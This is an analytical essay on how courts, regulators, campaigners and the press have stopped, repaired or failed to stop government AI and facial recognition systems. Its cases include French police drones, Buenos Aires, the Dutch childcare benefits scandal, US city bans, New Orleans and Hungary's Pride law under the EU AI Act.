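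The French government was already working on a legal framework for police drones. The prime minister had asked the Conseil d'État, which also advises the government, what rules the drones needed. The reply, the Conseil d'État's *Avis relatif à l’usage de dispositifs aéroportés de captation d’images* (2020), came in September, three months before it ruled against the Paris police as a court. A bill on "global security" then included an article authorising the flights. The ministry had 490 drones and planned to buy 631 more, according to Nouvel Hay's *Drôles de drones* (2021), a brief report on a small news site. If those figures are right, the ministry expected parliament to authorise the flights despite the ruling.

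France needed two attempts to pass a law on police drones. In May 2021 the Conseil constitutionnel, which reviews laws before they take effect, struck down the first version because it did not protect privacy well enough. Parliament then passed a narrower version that left out criminal investigations, and the council accepted most of it in January 2022. Police need a prefect's authorisation that limits the area and duration, and the drones may not record sound or carry automated facial recognition. A decree of 19 April 2023 put the system into practice. It lets police use drones to secure demonstrations, prevent terrorism, regulate traffic, watch borders and help with rescues, according to Vie publique's *Usage de drones par les forces de l'ordre* (2023).

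French police can therefore now lawfully do what the judges forbade in December 2020. The orders probably worked for about two years, although the police read the first one narrowly and still flew between May and December 2020. The litigation also shaped the law, since parliament would otherwise have had little reason to require a prefect's permission. But someone who joined a march in 2023 and did not want to be in a police archive was no better protected from filming than before, and had only a better chance of finding out who had authorised it.

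The case also did not make the ministry cautious about new tools. In November 2024 the CNIL issued it with a formal notice (*Décision n° MED-2024-150*, 2024) after inspecting the video analysis software used by investigators in the Paris police and the gendarmerie. The ministry evidently had not checked the software carefully enough, although concern for its reputation would be expected to make it more careful after a public reprimand.

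### Buenos Aires: a condition the city could not meet

In 2019 the city of Buenos Aires connected facial recognition to some of its street cameras to find fugitives. The software compared faces on camera with national identity registry photographs of people on a national wanted list, and raised an alert when it found a match. The city's own rules allowed police to search only for people on the list or named in a court order, and required them to destroy the data afterwards.

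The system's mistakes soon harmed people. Guillermo Ibarrola spent almost a week in custody in 2019 because he had the same name as a wanted man (Brodersen, *Reconocimiento facial*, 2025). According to figures the claimants presented, 141 of the 1,648 people police detained using the system, or about one in twelve, were not wanted for anything (Canal Abierto, *Revés judicial para el Gran Hermano porteño*, 2023).

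In 2020 the Argentine Observatory of Information Rights (ODIA) filed an *amparo*, a fast procedure for protecting constitutional rights. The Centre for Legal and Social Studies (CELS), a human rights organisation, joined the case. The first judge refused to suspend the system, but ODIA appealed successfully, and Judge Roberto Gallardo ordered the suspension on 11 April 2022.

The city had already switched the system off in April 2020 because it worked badly on people wearing pandemic masks, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Judge declares Buenos Aires’ Fugitive Facial Recognition System Unconstitutional*. The Buenos Aires court of first instance (2022) acknowledged this and reasoned that an order would not harm the public interest, since it would change nothing for the moment, while a restart might seriously harm people walking through the city. The order's effect was therefore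 to prevent a restart, which is hard to see because nothing happened. But the city very probably wanted the cameras back on, since masks were disappearing by 2022 and it fought the case for years.

The lawsuit's most important result may have been the evidence it uncovered. The national list contained fewer than 40,000 people, yet the city had requested biometric data from the identity registry about ten million times. Those requests concerned 7.5 million people, more than twice the city's population, according to CELS's *The Court of Appeals of the City of Buenos Aires confirmed the* (2023). An expert examination found that the city had loaded 15,459 people who were not on the list into the search engine (Amnesty International's *Sensing the Surveillance State* (2026)). A questionnaire filled in by the police would not have revealed this, which is a good reason to doubt the American inventories.

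In July 2022 the city's highest court removed Gallardo from the case at the city government's request (La Nación's *Reconocimiento facial* (2022)). On 7 September his replacement, Elena Liberatori, ruled that the article of the 2019 resolution that had set up the system was unconstitutional, because the city had implemented it without the protections that residents' rights required (Beccar Varela's *Judicial Power of the City of Buenos Aires* (2022)). The appeal court upheld her ruling in April 2023 and barred the city from restarting the system until it met the legal requirements, including proper oversight and a study of the software's effects.

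On paper, the ruling left room for the city to fix its procedures, much as Bridges did. Buenos Aires City Government's *Gestión de la Herramienta del Sistema de Identificación de Prófugos (SIP)* (2023) requires officials to verify each court order before they load a person's data into a fugitive identification tool. But the city also had to let somebody audit the software for bias, and in early 2024 the system was still off because the parties could not agree on an audit, according to Biometric Update's *Buenos Aires’ controversial facial recognition network remains in limbo*.

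An auditor can examine facial recognition at several depths. The simplest method is to feed in pictures and check whether errors fall more heavily on some groups. A deeper audit examines what data the system holds and who has access to it, and the most thorough takes the software apart and tests each component. Buenos Aires's contractor said it could not provide any information because it only held a commercial licence to another company's software. South Wales Police could fix its faults through testing and paperwork, but Buenos Aires had bought software it could not inspect. The seemingly modest audit requirement kept the city's system off for longer than many outright bans would have.

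The courts had lifted the suspension on condition that the system could be audited, according to *Controles al reconocimiento facial* (Abel, 2026), an October 2026 article on the Argentine news site AgendAR. The parties had not yet agreed on the kind of audit. The ruling also bars the supplier from training its own AI on footage from the city's cameras. The city now wants a different supplier, and judges would request each upload, instead of the software copying the national list automatically. If this goes ahead, the case will have gone from stopping the system to repairing it, and the repaired system will be considerably better than the original.

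Amnesty International found that the city, without waiting for the courts, had kept expanding its network of fixed and mobile cameras and drones and had refused to disclose where they were. In November 2025 the city bought a service from Clearview AI, an American company that identifies people by comparing a photograph with more than 70 billion images gathered from the internet. The service doesn't scan passers-by, so buying it did not necessarily breach the suspension, but it gave the city another way to identify people by their faces.

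The ruling did not bind anyone else either. Brodersen's article in the newspaper Clarín cites a regional study that counted six active facial recognition projects in Argentina, up from four in 2021. The province of Salta and the town of Tigre kept their systems running, and Santa Fe, Mendoza and Quilmes were planning new ones. Provincial ministers who read the Buenos Aires judgment could have learned that such systems endanger residents' rights, or only that they should avoid being sued.

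### Glukhin: a judgment against a state that had left

In August 2019 Nikolay Glukhin travelled on the Moscow underground with a life-size cardboard figure of a jailed protester. Police found pictures of him on social media and apparently used facial recognition to identify him. A few days later they arrested him in the underground, where he believed the cameras had located him. A Russian court fined him for failing to notify the authorities of a solo demonstration, and he took the case to the European Court of Human Rights.

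The European Court of Human Rights held that Russia had violated Glukhin's rights to private life and freedom of expression (*Judgment concerning the Russian Federation*, 2023). It found the use of facial recognition to process his data particularly intrusive because his demonstration had been peaceful and had endangered nobody. The court added that live facial recognition calls for even stronger safeguards (*Case of Glukhin v. Russia*, 2023). It awarded him €9,800 in compensation, and the judgment became final on 4 October 2023.

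The Council of Europe had expelled Russia more than a year earlier, in March 2022, after the invasion of Ukraine. Russia remained subject to the European Court of Human Rights until 16 September 2022, according to Biometric Update's *ECJ hits Russia with human rights violations due to facial recognition use* (the headline names the wrong court). The court may still rule on what Russia did before that date, but in June 2022 Russia passed a law declaring that it would not carry out judgments that became final after 15 March that year.

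Russia was never going to stop using facial recognition, and it had no need to repair or legalise its system. Within weeks of the ruling, activists knew of at least 595 cases in which the authorities had used the technology against dissenters, and the state was planning to extend it to the country's borders. Inside Russia, no independent court could take up the judgment, and newspapers and campaigners could no longer safely press the government over it.

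That makes the case a poor guide to what Strasbourg judgments usually achieve, but it does show the least a ruling can do. The court ruled in Glukhin's favour, and lawyers elsewhere got a precedent. The precedent may matter more, since Helfer and Voeten found that a judgment against one European country made reform more likely in others. A German or Polish citizen who objects to live facial recognition can now cite *Glukhin*, and unlike Russia, those countries are still subject to the court. So is Hungary, which is also an EU member and lost a case at the EU's Court of Justice in 2026.

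### Why some cases reach a judge

The five cases are not a random sample of what happens when government AI breaks the law, because a case gets this far only if somebody knows the system exists, somebody pays for a lawsuit, and the courts are independent enough to rule against the government. Established organisations supported or brought at least four of the five. Systems that intelligence services run in secret rarely reach a ruling, and neither do mundane ones that harm people a little at a time. Bridges and ODIA both lost at first, and if either had given up then, its case would not be among the five.

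A government can also drop a tool before a court rules. In August 2020, a few days before the Bridges judgment, the British Home Office scrapped a tool that sorted visa applications by risk, partly on the basis of nationality. Campaigners had sued, but the case had not yet reached a hearing. A list of rulings would leave this case out, although it is a clearer example of a government stopping than most of the cases on the list.

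An invented example shows how misleading it could be to study only rulings against governments. Suppose campaigners threaten to sue 20 public bodies over unlawful AI systems. Ten switch their systems off when they receive the lawyer's letter. The other ten, which value their systems more, fight, and five of them lose. Of those five, one stops using its system and four repair or legalise theirs. A researcher who studied only the five defeats would conclude that the law stops government AI one time in five, although 11 of the 20 systems ended.

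The error can also run the other way. If another 200 bodies break the same rule unnoticed, the law stops 5 percent of unlawful systems. Nobody knows the real numbers in any country, partly because the registers that would supply them are so incomplete.

The governments that fought rulings to the end were mostly defending policing tools they valued, and they found a way to keep them. This fits the enforcement account, but Buenos Aires is harder to explain that way. Its police wanted the system and nobody threatened the city with a fine, yet the system stayed off for more than four years after a judge ordered it off.

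| | SyRI, Netherlands | Bridges, United Kingdom | Police drones, France | Fugitive search, Buenos Aires | Glukhin, Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule used | Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights | Article 8, data protection law and the equality duty | Data protection law and the right to privacy | Argentine constitution and city law | Articles 8 and 10 of the European Convention |
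| Who sued | Five organisations and two individuals | A Cardiff resident, backed by Liberty | La Quadrature du Net and the Ligue des droits de l'Homme; the regulator also acted | ODIA and CELS | The protester |
| What the court or regulator decided | Legislation had no binding force | Declaration that the use was unlawful; no ban | Stop flights until a legal framework existed | Keep the system off until it met legal requirements | Finding of violation and €9,800 |
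| What the government did within a year | Dropped SyRI and did not appeal | Paused and began rewriting its policies | Kept flying after the first order; sought a law | Appealed and lost; system stayed off | Nothing; had already refused to carry out such rulings |
| Latest position | Law on pooling data in force since March 2025 | Millions of faces scanned a year; Home Office has consulted on a statute | Flights lawful with a prefect's authorisation | Suspension lifted in October 2026 on condition of an audit | Russia remains outside the court's system |
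| Outcome | Stopping, then legalising a wider practice | Procedural repair | Legalising afterwards | Stopping, perhaps followed by repair | None of the three |

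## Campaigns, press exposure and local bans

Governments also drop AI systems without a court order, sometimes after protests or newspaper stories and sometimes because the software doesn't work. *Automating Public Services* (Redden, Brand and colleagues, 2022) collects 61 cases in which public bodies paused, cancelled or banned automated systems that make decisions or help officials make them. Just over half were in North America, and the rest were in Europe, Australia and New Zealand.

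The researchers, from the Data Justice Lab, did most of the searching in 2020. They asked academics and campaign groups for examples, then looked through news reports, government documents and organisations' websites. In 31 cases the system was already in use. Another 12 systems never got past development or testing. The remaining 18 cases were bans or moratoriums, many of them on facial recognition. The researchers classed these as pre-emptive, although some of the police forces may already have been testing the technology.

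| Factor behind the decision | Cases out of 61 |
|---|---|
| Government doubts about whether the system worked | 31 |
| Criticism or protest by civil society | 26 |
| Critical media investigation | 24 |
| Legal action | 19 |
| Government concern about privacy, fairness or discrimination | 13 |
| Critical review by a government body | 12 |
| Political intervention | 8 |
| Problems with procurement or ownership | 6 |
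| Other | 5 |
| The company withdrew the system | 3 |

Most cases had more than one factor, so the counts add up to 147. Nine of the 19 cases under "legal action" were city council bans, and about ten were lawsuits or formal complaints, including the lawsuit that ended SyRI. Campaigners and journalists therefore appear in the list much more often than litigants. But the most common factor was doubt about whether the system worked, which can lead a government to drop a tool even when no rule requires it.

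Critical media coverage preceded 24 of the 61 decisions, or 39 percent, but the list contains only cancellations, so it can't show how often criticism leads to one. If another 1,000 similar systems stayed in use and journalists had criticised 40 of them, then 24 of the 64 criticised systems ended, about 38 percent, against 4 percent of the rest, and coverage would seem to have a large effect. If journalists had criticised 390 of the 1,000, about 6 percent of both criticised and uncriticised systems would have ended. Nobody knows which figure is closer to the true number. The search method was also more likely to find publicised cases, since a system that an agency quietly switched off would rarely appear in a newspaper or a campaigner's files.

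Criticism can also go on for years without result. Australia's "robodebt" scheme wrongly told thousands of welfare recipients that the state had overpaid them and left them to prove otherwise. It ran for nearly four years despite critical reviews, press coverage and legal challenges.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In the Netherlands, the state pays part of the cost of childcare for working parents. The benefits office, then part of the tax authority, used a risk-scoring model to choose which applications its staff should check. The office had developed the model from examples of correct and incorrect applications. From at least March 2016 to October 2018, one of the model's risk indicators used the applicant's nationality.

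The model only selected people for checking, and much of the harm came afterwards. Officials treated minor paperwork mistakes as fraud and demanded that parents repay everything they had received, which drove many families into serious debt. A fairer algorithm would have spread these demands more evenly, but they would have been just as harsh.

The use of nationality broke data protection law, and the Netherlands had a regulator to enforce it. The regulator received two tip-offs in 2017. When it asked, the benefits office replied that it held no data on second nationalities. The junior minister responsible later told parliament that this was untrue and that the office did not correct it until April 2019 (Staatssecretaris van Financiën, 2021).

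By then journalists at the broadcaster RTL and the newspaper *Trouw* were reporting on what had happened to the parents. Two members of parliament, Pieter Omtzigt and Renske Leijten, kept pressing ministers for documents and explanations, even though Omtzigt's own party was in the government. In December 2020 a parliamentary committee found that the parents had suffered an unprecedented injustice. Prime Minister Mark Rutte's cabinet resigned on 15 January 2021.

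The benefits office stopped using the model in July 2020, the same month the regulator published its findings. The regulator had meant to announce a sanction that autumn but did not have enough staff, according to Computable, a Dutch technology magazine. It announced a €2.75 million fine in December 2021, 17 months after the office stopped using the model. In April 2022 it issued a second fine, of €3.7 million, over a blacklist of suspected fraudsters that the tax authority had kept for years without a legal basis and with inaccurate data (Holla's *Tijdlijn 5 jaar AVG* (2023) lists both fines).

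Fines on a public body are rare in this field, but these came too late to explain why the office gave up its model, although the prospect of a fine may have played some part. The money also stayed within the state, and Nextens, a Dutch tax publisher, described the second fine as the government fining itself. The junior minister called the first fine very painful, apologised to the parents again and did not contest it, but by then exposure had already forced the government to admit the facts.

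The cabinet's resignation was also a milder political penalty than it looks. An election was due two months later, Rutte's party won it, and he led the next government too.

The scandal changed how the state handles such systems. The benefits office began testing a simpler way of choosing whom to check, starting with 500 applications for rent support. A new inspectorate for taxes, benefits and customs started work in January 2022. In April 2024, the regulator placed the tax authority under closer supervision for five years.

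In August 2025 the regulator wrote that it could not establish whether the tax authority's automated selection of people for checks was lawful (Ministerie van Financiën, *Reactie n.a.v. brief AP over geautomatiseerde selectie en het voorkomen van discriminatie*, 2025, a memo to the minister). The tax authority did not regularly check its tools for discrimination and could not show that a person always meaningfully reviewed the computer's selection. The ministry promised a plan by December.

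The regulator interviewed 32 people for its next assessment, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Herbeoordeling privacyorganisatie van de Belastingdienst* (2026), and found clear improvement but considerable remaining problems. Staff had no central store of legal advice, for example, so they kept their own files and asked colleagues whether anyone had already answered a question.

The benefits office is now separate from the tax authority, so these findings do not show how it treats parents today. They do suggest that a scandal that brings down a cabinet can end the use of one algorithm fairly quickly and still leave the organisation behind it struggling five years later. The managerial account explains this well, since the staff seem willing but badly organised. It explains the false answer in 2017 less well, unless the official who gave it didn't know what the office held.

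### City bans on police facial recognition

In May 2019 San Francisco became the first American city to ban its police and other departments from using facial recognition (Mehrotra, 2019, *San Francisco Bans Facial-Recognition Tools for Its Police and Other City Departments*). By May 2024, 21 cities or counties and the state of Vermont had voted for bans. These bans are a useful test of weakly enforced rules because the councils that pass them rely mainly on the police to monitor their own compliance.

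Some bans prohibited less than their names implied. The Markup's *Police Say They Can Use Facial Recognition, Despite Bans* (2021) examined 17 bans and found six cities where officials described ways around them. Pittsburgh's ordinance, for example, did not cover technology run by another government body, so its police could comply with it and still get matches from the state of Pennsylvania's system. Ricky Burgess, a council member who voted for the ordinance under protest, called it "simply for window dressing".

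Officers in other cities broke bans that did cover what they were doing. MacMillan (2024), in the *Washington Post*, reported that police in San Francisco and Austin had asked neighbouring forces to run suspects' photographs through facial recognition. A 2020 Austin council resolution prohibited city employees from using information obtained through facial recognition, except in cases of imminent danger. Even so, Austin officers received results from at least 13 searches by the police in Leander, a suburb whose force had a contract with Clearview AI. They had made explicit requests in at least six cases. One detective wrote that the robbery unit had recommended the Leander officer who ran the searches.

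San Francisco's police reported five requests to outside agencies for facial recognition searches in 2020 and 2021, none of which produced a match. A spokesman said the requests had violated the ordinance and the department had not authorised them. The department investigated all five internally but would not say whether it had disciplined anyone, and the city imposed no consequences. Austin's police also said nobody had authorised their searches, and promised a review. The campaign group Secure Justice then sued San Francisco's police, arguing that the problem was wider than the department admitted. By then the department had acknowledged six breaches and blamed most of them on two officers, according to Biometric Update's *San Francisco police hit with lawsuit over facial recognition use*.

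These breaches don't show that the bans failed. Without a ban, detectives in a large city would probably have searched faces more than six times in several years, so San Francisco's ban may have prevented most searches. The ACLU of Northern California's *The Fight Against Surveillance in San Francisco* credits the ban with keeping facial recognition out of the police surveillance of the 2020 Black Lives Matter protests. The ACLU, a civil liberties group, campaigned for such laws, so it has a reason to think they work.

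The true number of searches may also be higher. Chesa Boudin, a former San Francisco district attorney, said that police commonly circulated suspects' pictures to other forces, which might run a search and send back a name unasked. The police spokesman called this an "outlandish conspiracy theory". But in one such case, which reached court in 2020, a regional intelligence centre had sent the police a match for a man suspected of firing a gun. The police maintained that officers had already recognised him.

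### Live alerts in New Orleans

New Orleans had a partial ban on facial recognition. Its police had used the technology for years when the city did not allow it, according to Axios' *New Orleans delays decision on facial recognition expansion* (2025). A 2022 ordinance legalised some of this use, permitting searches in particular investigations but not general surveillance.

In the same year Project NOLA, a private non-profit, added live facial recognition to its network of more than 5,000 cameras. Bryan Lagarde, a former police officer, founded and runs the organisation. About 200 of its cameras compare the faces of passers-by with a "hot list" of roughly 250 people, some of whom Lagarde has chosen (Michigan Public's *Live cameras are tracking faces in New Orleans. Who should control them?* (2025)). When the system found a possible match, it sent an alert to officers' phones. The alerts went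 on for at least two years, according to Axios' *New Orleans may be first U.S. city to use live AI* (2025), which summarises the *Washington Post* investigation that revealed them in May 2025.

The city's police superintendent, Anne Kirkpatrick, had paused the alerts the month before, while the newspaper was asking questions. She says she had decided for herself that they might break the ordinance. The pause also came after an internal audit, which followed media coverage and complaints from residents, according to Biometric Update's *Project NOLA's facial recognition push raises legal and civil rights questions*. The press probably influenced the timing, but it is hard to say how much.

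Lagarde told reporters that despite the pause he still sent the police "unsolicited" tips when a camera spotted someone they were looking for. *New Orleans Police Continuing to Use Live Face Recognition Despite City Law* (Stanley 2026), an ACLU article, describes emails showing that officers were still sending Lagarde photographs of suspects in November 2025. Matthew Wollenweber, a privacy researcher who had obtained the emails, complained about the officers, but the department dismissed his complaints, saying that such requests were not a "use" of facial recognition.

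Project NOLA complained of the opposite problem, saying that police requests for video clips had fallen by nearly 80 percent since May, after supervisors allegedly warned officers that they could face discipline (Biometric Update's *New Orleans crime camera network limits police over video release policy*). Wollenweber found no order telling officers to stop. Both accounts could be right if the warnings were informal and some detectives ignored them. If so, the threat of discipline changed police behaviour much more than the ordinance had without outside scrutiny. However, the figure comes from Project NOLA, which has an interest in showing that the restrictions hurt investigations.

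Kirkpatrick wanted the law changed, as the French interior ministry did with its drones. A proposed ordinance would have authorised the live alerts (Agaro, 2025, *Project Dystopia*), but council member Oliver Thomas, then running for mayor, withdrew it in August 2025 for further study. His campaign also mentioned a new state law on federal immigration enforcement. The council did not legalise the practice or close the gap that let a private network continue it. In December, Project NOLA restored officers' remote access to its cameras, which it had cut off in a separate dispute, but the face alerts stayed suspended (Biometric Update, *Project NOLA reopens network to New Orleans police*).

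### What campaigners need

Campaigners can't use a rule until they know somebody has broken it, and facial recognition is easy to hide. Police usually treat a match as a lead rather than evidence, so they rarely mention it in their reports, and the suspect may never find out. San Francisco's breaches came to light because its ordinance requires the police to report each year on their surveillance technology. In Austin the *Post* had to rely on public records requests and leaked documents. Records requests depend on cooperation from the people under scrutiny, and Wollenweber received nothing dated after November 2025.

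Disclosure can end the use of a system even when no rule prohibits it. In 2001 the ACLU obtained the logs of a live facial recognition system in Tampa, Florida, and found that it had not identified a single person from the police database. The police department then admitted it had not used the software for months. This was an easy victory, though, because the police lost nothing by giving the system up.

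The wording of a rule affects how much an official can dispute. Where the bans clearly covered searches by other forces, as in Austin, the police could say only that nobody had authorised the searches. In New Orleans the department argued about the word "use", and the complaint led to nothing. In a similar dispute in Northampton, Massachusetts, the police chief thought officers could accept matches from businesses and other agencies, while an ACLU lawyer read the same law as forbidding it. The Dutch government could not argue in the same way, because most people can see what is wrong with scoring parents by nationality.

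Even a clear rule and a competent regulator may not be enough if officials give false answers. Dutch reporters had sources among the parents and could keep publishing when ministers were evasive, and opposition politicians could quote their reporting in parliament. This takes a free press with the money to follow one story for years, which a local paper with three reporters probably couldn't do.

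Finally, someone in government has to fear the consequences. Elections can create that fear, but voters don't always side with the campaigners. According to Stanley, Chicago and Detroit bought technology similar to New Orleans's but never turned it on because they realised how much opposition it would cause. In San Francisco, however, voters approved Proposition E in March 2024, which exempted police drones and surveillance cameras from parts of the city's surveillance law. Bultman's *Provision in Megabill Could Lead to More Surveillance in SF* describes further proposals to weaken that law.

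One of those proposals concerns the law's main means of enforcement, which is lawsuits by residents. If residents sue the city for breaking the law and win, the city pays their lawyers. Supervisor Matt Dorsey wants to end those payments, saying they encourage baseless lawsuits, according to EFF, a digital rights group that opposes the change. Residents could still sue without the payments, but few could afford to.

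Voters have no control over Project NOLA, which is a non-profit. A visitor to Bourbon Street told a reporter that a city could at least say people had voted for it, but a non-profit could not. Lagarde owns the network, and his relatives hold most of the seats on its board.

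## Hungary's facial recognition law and the EU AI Act

Hungary's dispute over facial recognition, like the one in New Orleans, depended on the wording of a rule, in this case the term "real-time" in the EU's AI Act. The Act's ban on live facial recognition by police took effect on 2 February 2025. Six weeks later the Hungarian parliament passed a law that banned Pride marches and let police use facial recognition to identify people who attended them. Prime Minister Viktor Orbán, a nationalist in office since 2010, had already told the organisers not to bother preparing that year's march.

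### What Article 5 bans

Article 5(1)(h) of the Act bans police from using real-time remote biometric identification in publicly accessible places, with three exceptions. Police may use it to look for missing people and victims of crimes such as abduction, to prevent a terrorist attack or another imminent threat to life, and to search for suspects in certain serious crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years. The state must first pass a law with safeguards, and a court or independent authority normally has to approve each use.

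A Pride march fits none of the Act's exceptions. In Hungary, organising a banned march was punishable by up to a year in prison, and attending one by a fine of up to €500. Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the Act for the European Parliament, argued that Hungary would break it even if the government presented the march as a terrorist threat, according to heise online's *Pride parades*.

The Act is much more lenient about searches that police run afterwards. It classes them as high-risk, as Liberties' *Hungary's new biometric surveillance laws violate the AI Act* explains, and the duties for high-risk systems now start only in December 2027. If an officer photographs a woman at a march and the system identifies her two minutes later, the search is live and Article 5 bans it. If the officer uploads the picture two days later, Article 5 does not apply, but she can get the same fine. One purpose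 of the ban is to stop surveillance from discouraging people from demonstrating, but the prospect of a later search would discourage them almost as much.

### How fast is real-time?

Hungary keeps a register of biometric templates, numerical descriptions of faces made from the photographs on identity cards, passports and driving licences. EDRi's *New biometric surveillance laws in Hungary*, a joint legal analysis by four civil society organisations, describes two ways police can search the register. In the standard procedure, they send a picture to a forensic institute, where two experts must independently agree on a match. For petty offences, police can connect to the system directly and upload a still image. The system returns codes for the five closest matches, and an officer decides which may be the suspect.

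The four organisations argue that the quicker procedure counts as real-time. The Act's definition includes "limited short delays", so that police cannot avoid the ban by waiting a few minutes. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a delay is significant at least once the person has probably left the place. A march lasts for hours, Hungarian police commonly film demonstrations, and the organisations believe that officers can open a petty offence case on the spot. An officer could then upload a frame of video and get five possible matches while the marcher was still in the street.

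This is a good argument about what the police could do, but Article 5 bans the use of such a system, so whether the police breached it depends on what they did. The organisations acknowledged that they had inferred police practice from the legislation and had asked the police to confirm it. They also objected that nothing in Hungarian law requires officers to wait until a demonstration is over.

Hungary could also have argued that the ban did not cover petty offences. The AI Act defines law enforcement in terms of criminal offences, and Hungary does not class attending a banned march as a crime. The organisations reply that Hungarian data protection law treats police work on petty offences as law enforcement, but the same definition lists petty offences separately from crimes, which weakens this argument. Their better argument is that organising a banned march is a crime, and cameras used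 to find the organiser also scan everyone else. It would also be odd if the Act protected a suspected burglar from live face scans but not a jaywalker.

In March 2025 Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said the Commission would not hesitate to act to uphold EU law, but that a breach of the AI Act depended on whether police ran the searches live or after the event. He said one could assume a breach if they ran them live, and that data protection law applied either way.

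Only the Hungarian authorities knew how the system worked in practice. Between March and July 2025 the Hungarian Civil Liberties Union (HCLU) sent information requests to the police, the ministries and the other bodies involved. They refused to disclose the software's brand, accuracy or processing speed, according to Háttér Society, Hungarian Civil Liberties Union and Hungarian Helsinki Committee's *Submission for the Thematic Report of the Special Rapporteur* (2025). Without the processing speed, outsiders could not tell whether police could identify marchers before they went home. The police also said they collected no figures on wrongful identifications.

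### The marches of 2025

Parliament passed the law on 18 March 2025 without public consultation. The Hungarian National Assembly's *Act III of 2025* (2025) bans any assembly that violates the 2021 section of the child protection law that prohibits showing minors content that portrays or promotes homosexuality or gender change. It also lets police use facial recognition to identify unknown suspects in any petty offence. Previously, they could do this only for petty offences punishable by confinement. The rules took effect on 15 April.

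The AI Act did not deter the government from passing this law. Article 99(8) let Hungary decide whether to fine its own police, and it had until August 2025 to name the authorities that would enforce the Act. When the marchers set off in June, Hungary may have had no one responsible for acting on a breach.

Budapest's liberal mayor, Gergely Karácsony, tried to get around the ban by declaring the march a municipal event, which the assembly rules do not cover. The police banned it anyway, and the justice minister threatened the organisers with prison. The march went ahead on 28 June and drew the largest crowd in its history. *Budapest police say won't prosecute Pride participants* (Silk, 2025) gives the organisers' figure of over 200,000, compared with an earlier record of 35,000. Other estimates from the organisers range from 100,000 to 400,000. Fear of the cameras may have kept some people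 at home, but the ban evidently led many more to attend.

On 7 July the police announced that they would not proceed against anyone who had marched. They said that the organisers' contradictory statements and the city's involvement might have led people to believe the event was legal (Telex's *Police will not initiate proceedings against Budapest Pride participants* (2025)). They did not mention the AI Act or any other EU law.

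The police explanation has some basis, since the mayor had told people that the march was lawful. But the size of the crowd probably mattered more. If each case had taken an officer half an hour, 200,000 cases would have taken 100,000 hours, or more than 50 years of one officer's working time. Facial recognition can identify people quickly, but someone still has to open the file, issue the fine and answer any appeal. When HCLU asked how police would handle thousands of identified demonstrators, the police replied only that the law allowed them to merge related cases. Fining a large part of the capital's population less than a year before an election would also have been unpopular.

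Pécs, a city near the Croatian border, held its own Pride march on 4 October, again despite a police ban, which Hungary's supreme court, the Kúria, had upheld. A few days earlier, three organisations urged the Commission to sue Hungary and ask the EU's Court of Justice for interim measures, which can suspend a national law until the court decides the case (ECNL's *Civil society urges the European Commission to uphold the AI Act* (2025)). No such measures were in place when the march was held. The sponsors of a bill to repeal Act III, published by the Hungarian National Assembly, wrote that much the same happened in Pécs as in Budapest, where police had left the marchers alone. Pécs is a far smaller city, so crowd size cannot fully explain why the police held back. They may have found it awkward to fine marchers in Pécs after leaving those in Budapest alone.

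People saw facial recognition vans at both marches, according to ECNL's *Challenging facial recognition in Hungary*. Police therefore had the equipment there, but may not have identified anyone on the spot. They may have avoided live searches because of Article 5 of the AI Act, in which case the Act did change what they did. It is just as possible that they never planned any live searches, or that they ran some and told nobody. The police refused to release the information that would settle the question.

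The authorities did pursue the organisers. Police questioned Géza Buzás-Hábel, who organised the Pécs march, as a criminal suspect, and in December they recommended charges against Mayor Karácsony. Prosecutors charged Karácsony in late January 2026 and Buzás-Hábel in February, according to news reports cited in the Hungarian Helsinki Committee's *A gyülekezési joggal kapcsolatos jogszabály-módosítási javaslatok* (2026), a set of proposals for changing the law. Prosecuting two organisers is far easier than fining 200,000 people, and it may deter future organisers just as well.

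By then campaigners could use the AI Act in their arguments, and more than 40 organisations had signed an open letter asking the Commission to investigate. But the police and the prosecutors carried on as before.

### An election and a court ruling, nine days apart

Orbán lost the election of 12 April 2026. According to *Hungary* (Wahl 2026), a chronology of events affecting the rule of law, Péter Magyar's centre-right Tisza party won 141 of the 199 seats, enough to change the constitution. On 21 April the Court of Justice ruled against Hungary in case C-769/22. Magyar took office on 9 May.

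The ruling concerned the 2021 child protection law, not AI. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2025) explains that the Commission had challenged the law under EU rules on services, audiovisual media and e-commerce, as well as on fundamental rights. The judges found breaches of those rights and, for the first time, of the basic values listed in Article 2 of the EU's founding treaty. The ruling also undermined the Pride ban, because Act III forbade marches by referring to a section of the child protection law that the Court had found contrary to EU law.

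On 4 June prosecutors dropped the charges against both organisers, citing the ruling. It gave them a sound legal reason, but it probably would not have been enough under the old government. Prosecutors had charged the mayor seven months after the Court's adviser recommended the same ruling in June 2025. According to the Hungarian Helsinki Committee, the Kúria was still ruling on Pride bans without regard to EU law in March 2026. The election was probably not enough on its own either, because without the ruling prosecutors would have had to find another legal ground or wait for parliament to change the law after Tisza won.

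Police announced on 29 May that they would allow the 2026 Budapest Pride march (Washington Blade, 2026), although the provisions they had used to ban it a year earlier were still in force. They did not have to explain the change, because police publish their reasons only when they ban an assembly. Szabolcs Hegyi, a legal expert at HCLU, told Czene (2026) that the police could have reasoned that the ruling had left the ban without substance. Because they had not given this reason, he suspected that they had banned the 2025 march on the prime minister's instructions and allowed the 2026 march because the prime minister had changed.

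If Hegyi is right, the police obeyed the government on both occasions and the text of the law hardly mattered. They would then have behaved the same way without the AI Act. Hegyi warned that a future government could use the provision again, which is why HCLU wanted parliament to repeal it.

On 13 October parliament voted by 139 to 51 to remove the anti-LGBT passages from the child protection law (Hürriyet Daily News' *Hungary cuts anti-LGBT legislation* (2026)). Magyar said this would bring Hungary into line with EU rules, while Orbán's party, Fidesz, accused the government of yielding to EU pressure. Both were describing much the same thing, since the Court's judgment obliged Hungary to change the law. But the new Tisza government also wanted better relations with Brussels and might eventually have changed the law without the judgment.

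### Lawsuits and frozen money

The EU can penalize a member state, so Hungary is a better test of enforcement than most of the earlier cases. One route is an infringement proceeding, in which the Commission writes to the government and issues a formal opinion before suing. A fine normally takes a second case, because the first judgment usually only declares that the state has broken EU law.

Even the first judgment can take years. The judgment on the child protection law came in April 2026, 58 months after parliament passed the law in June 2021. If the Commission had opened a case against Act III in March 2025 and it had taken as long, the judgment would have come in January 2030. Interim measures could have shortened the wait, but the Commission would have had to ask for them.

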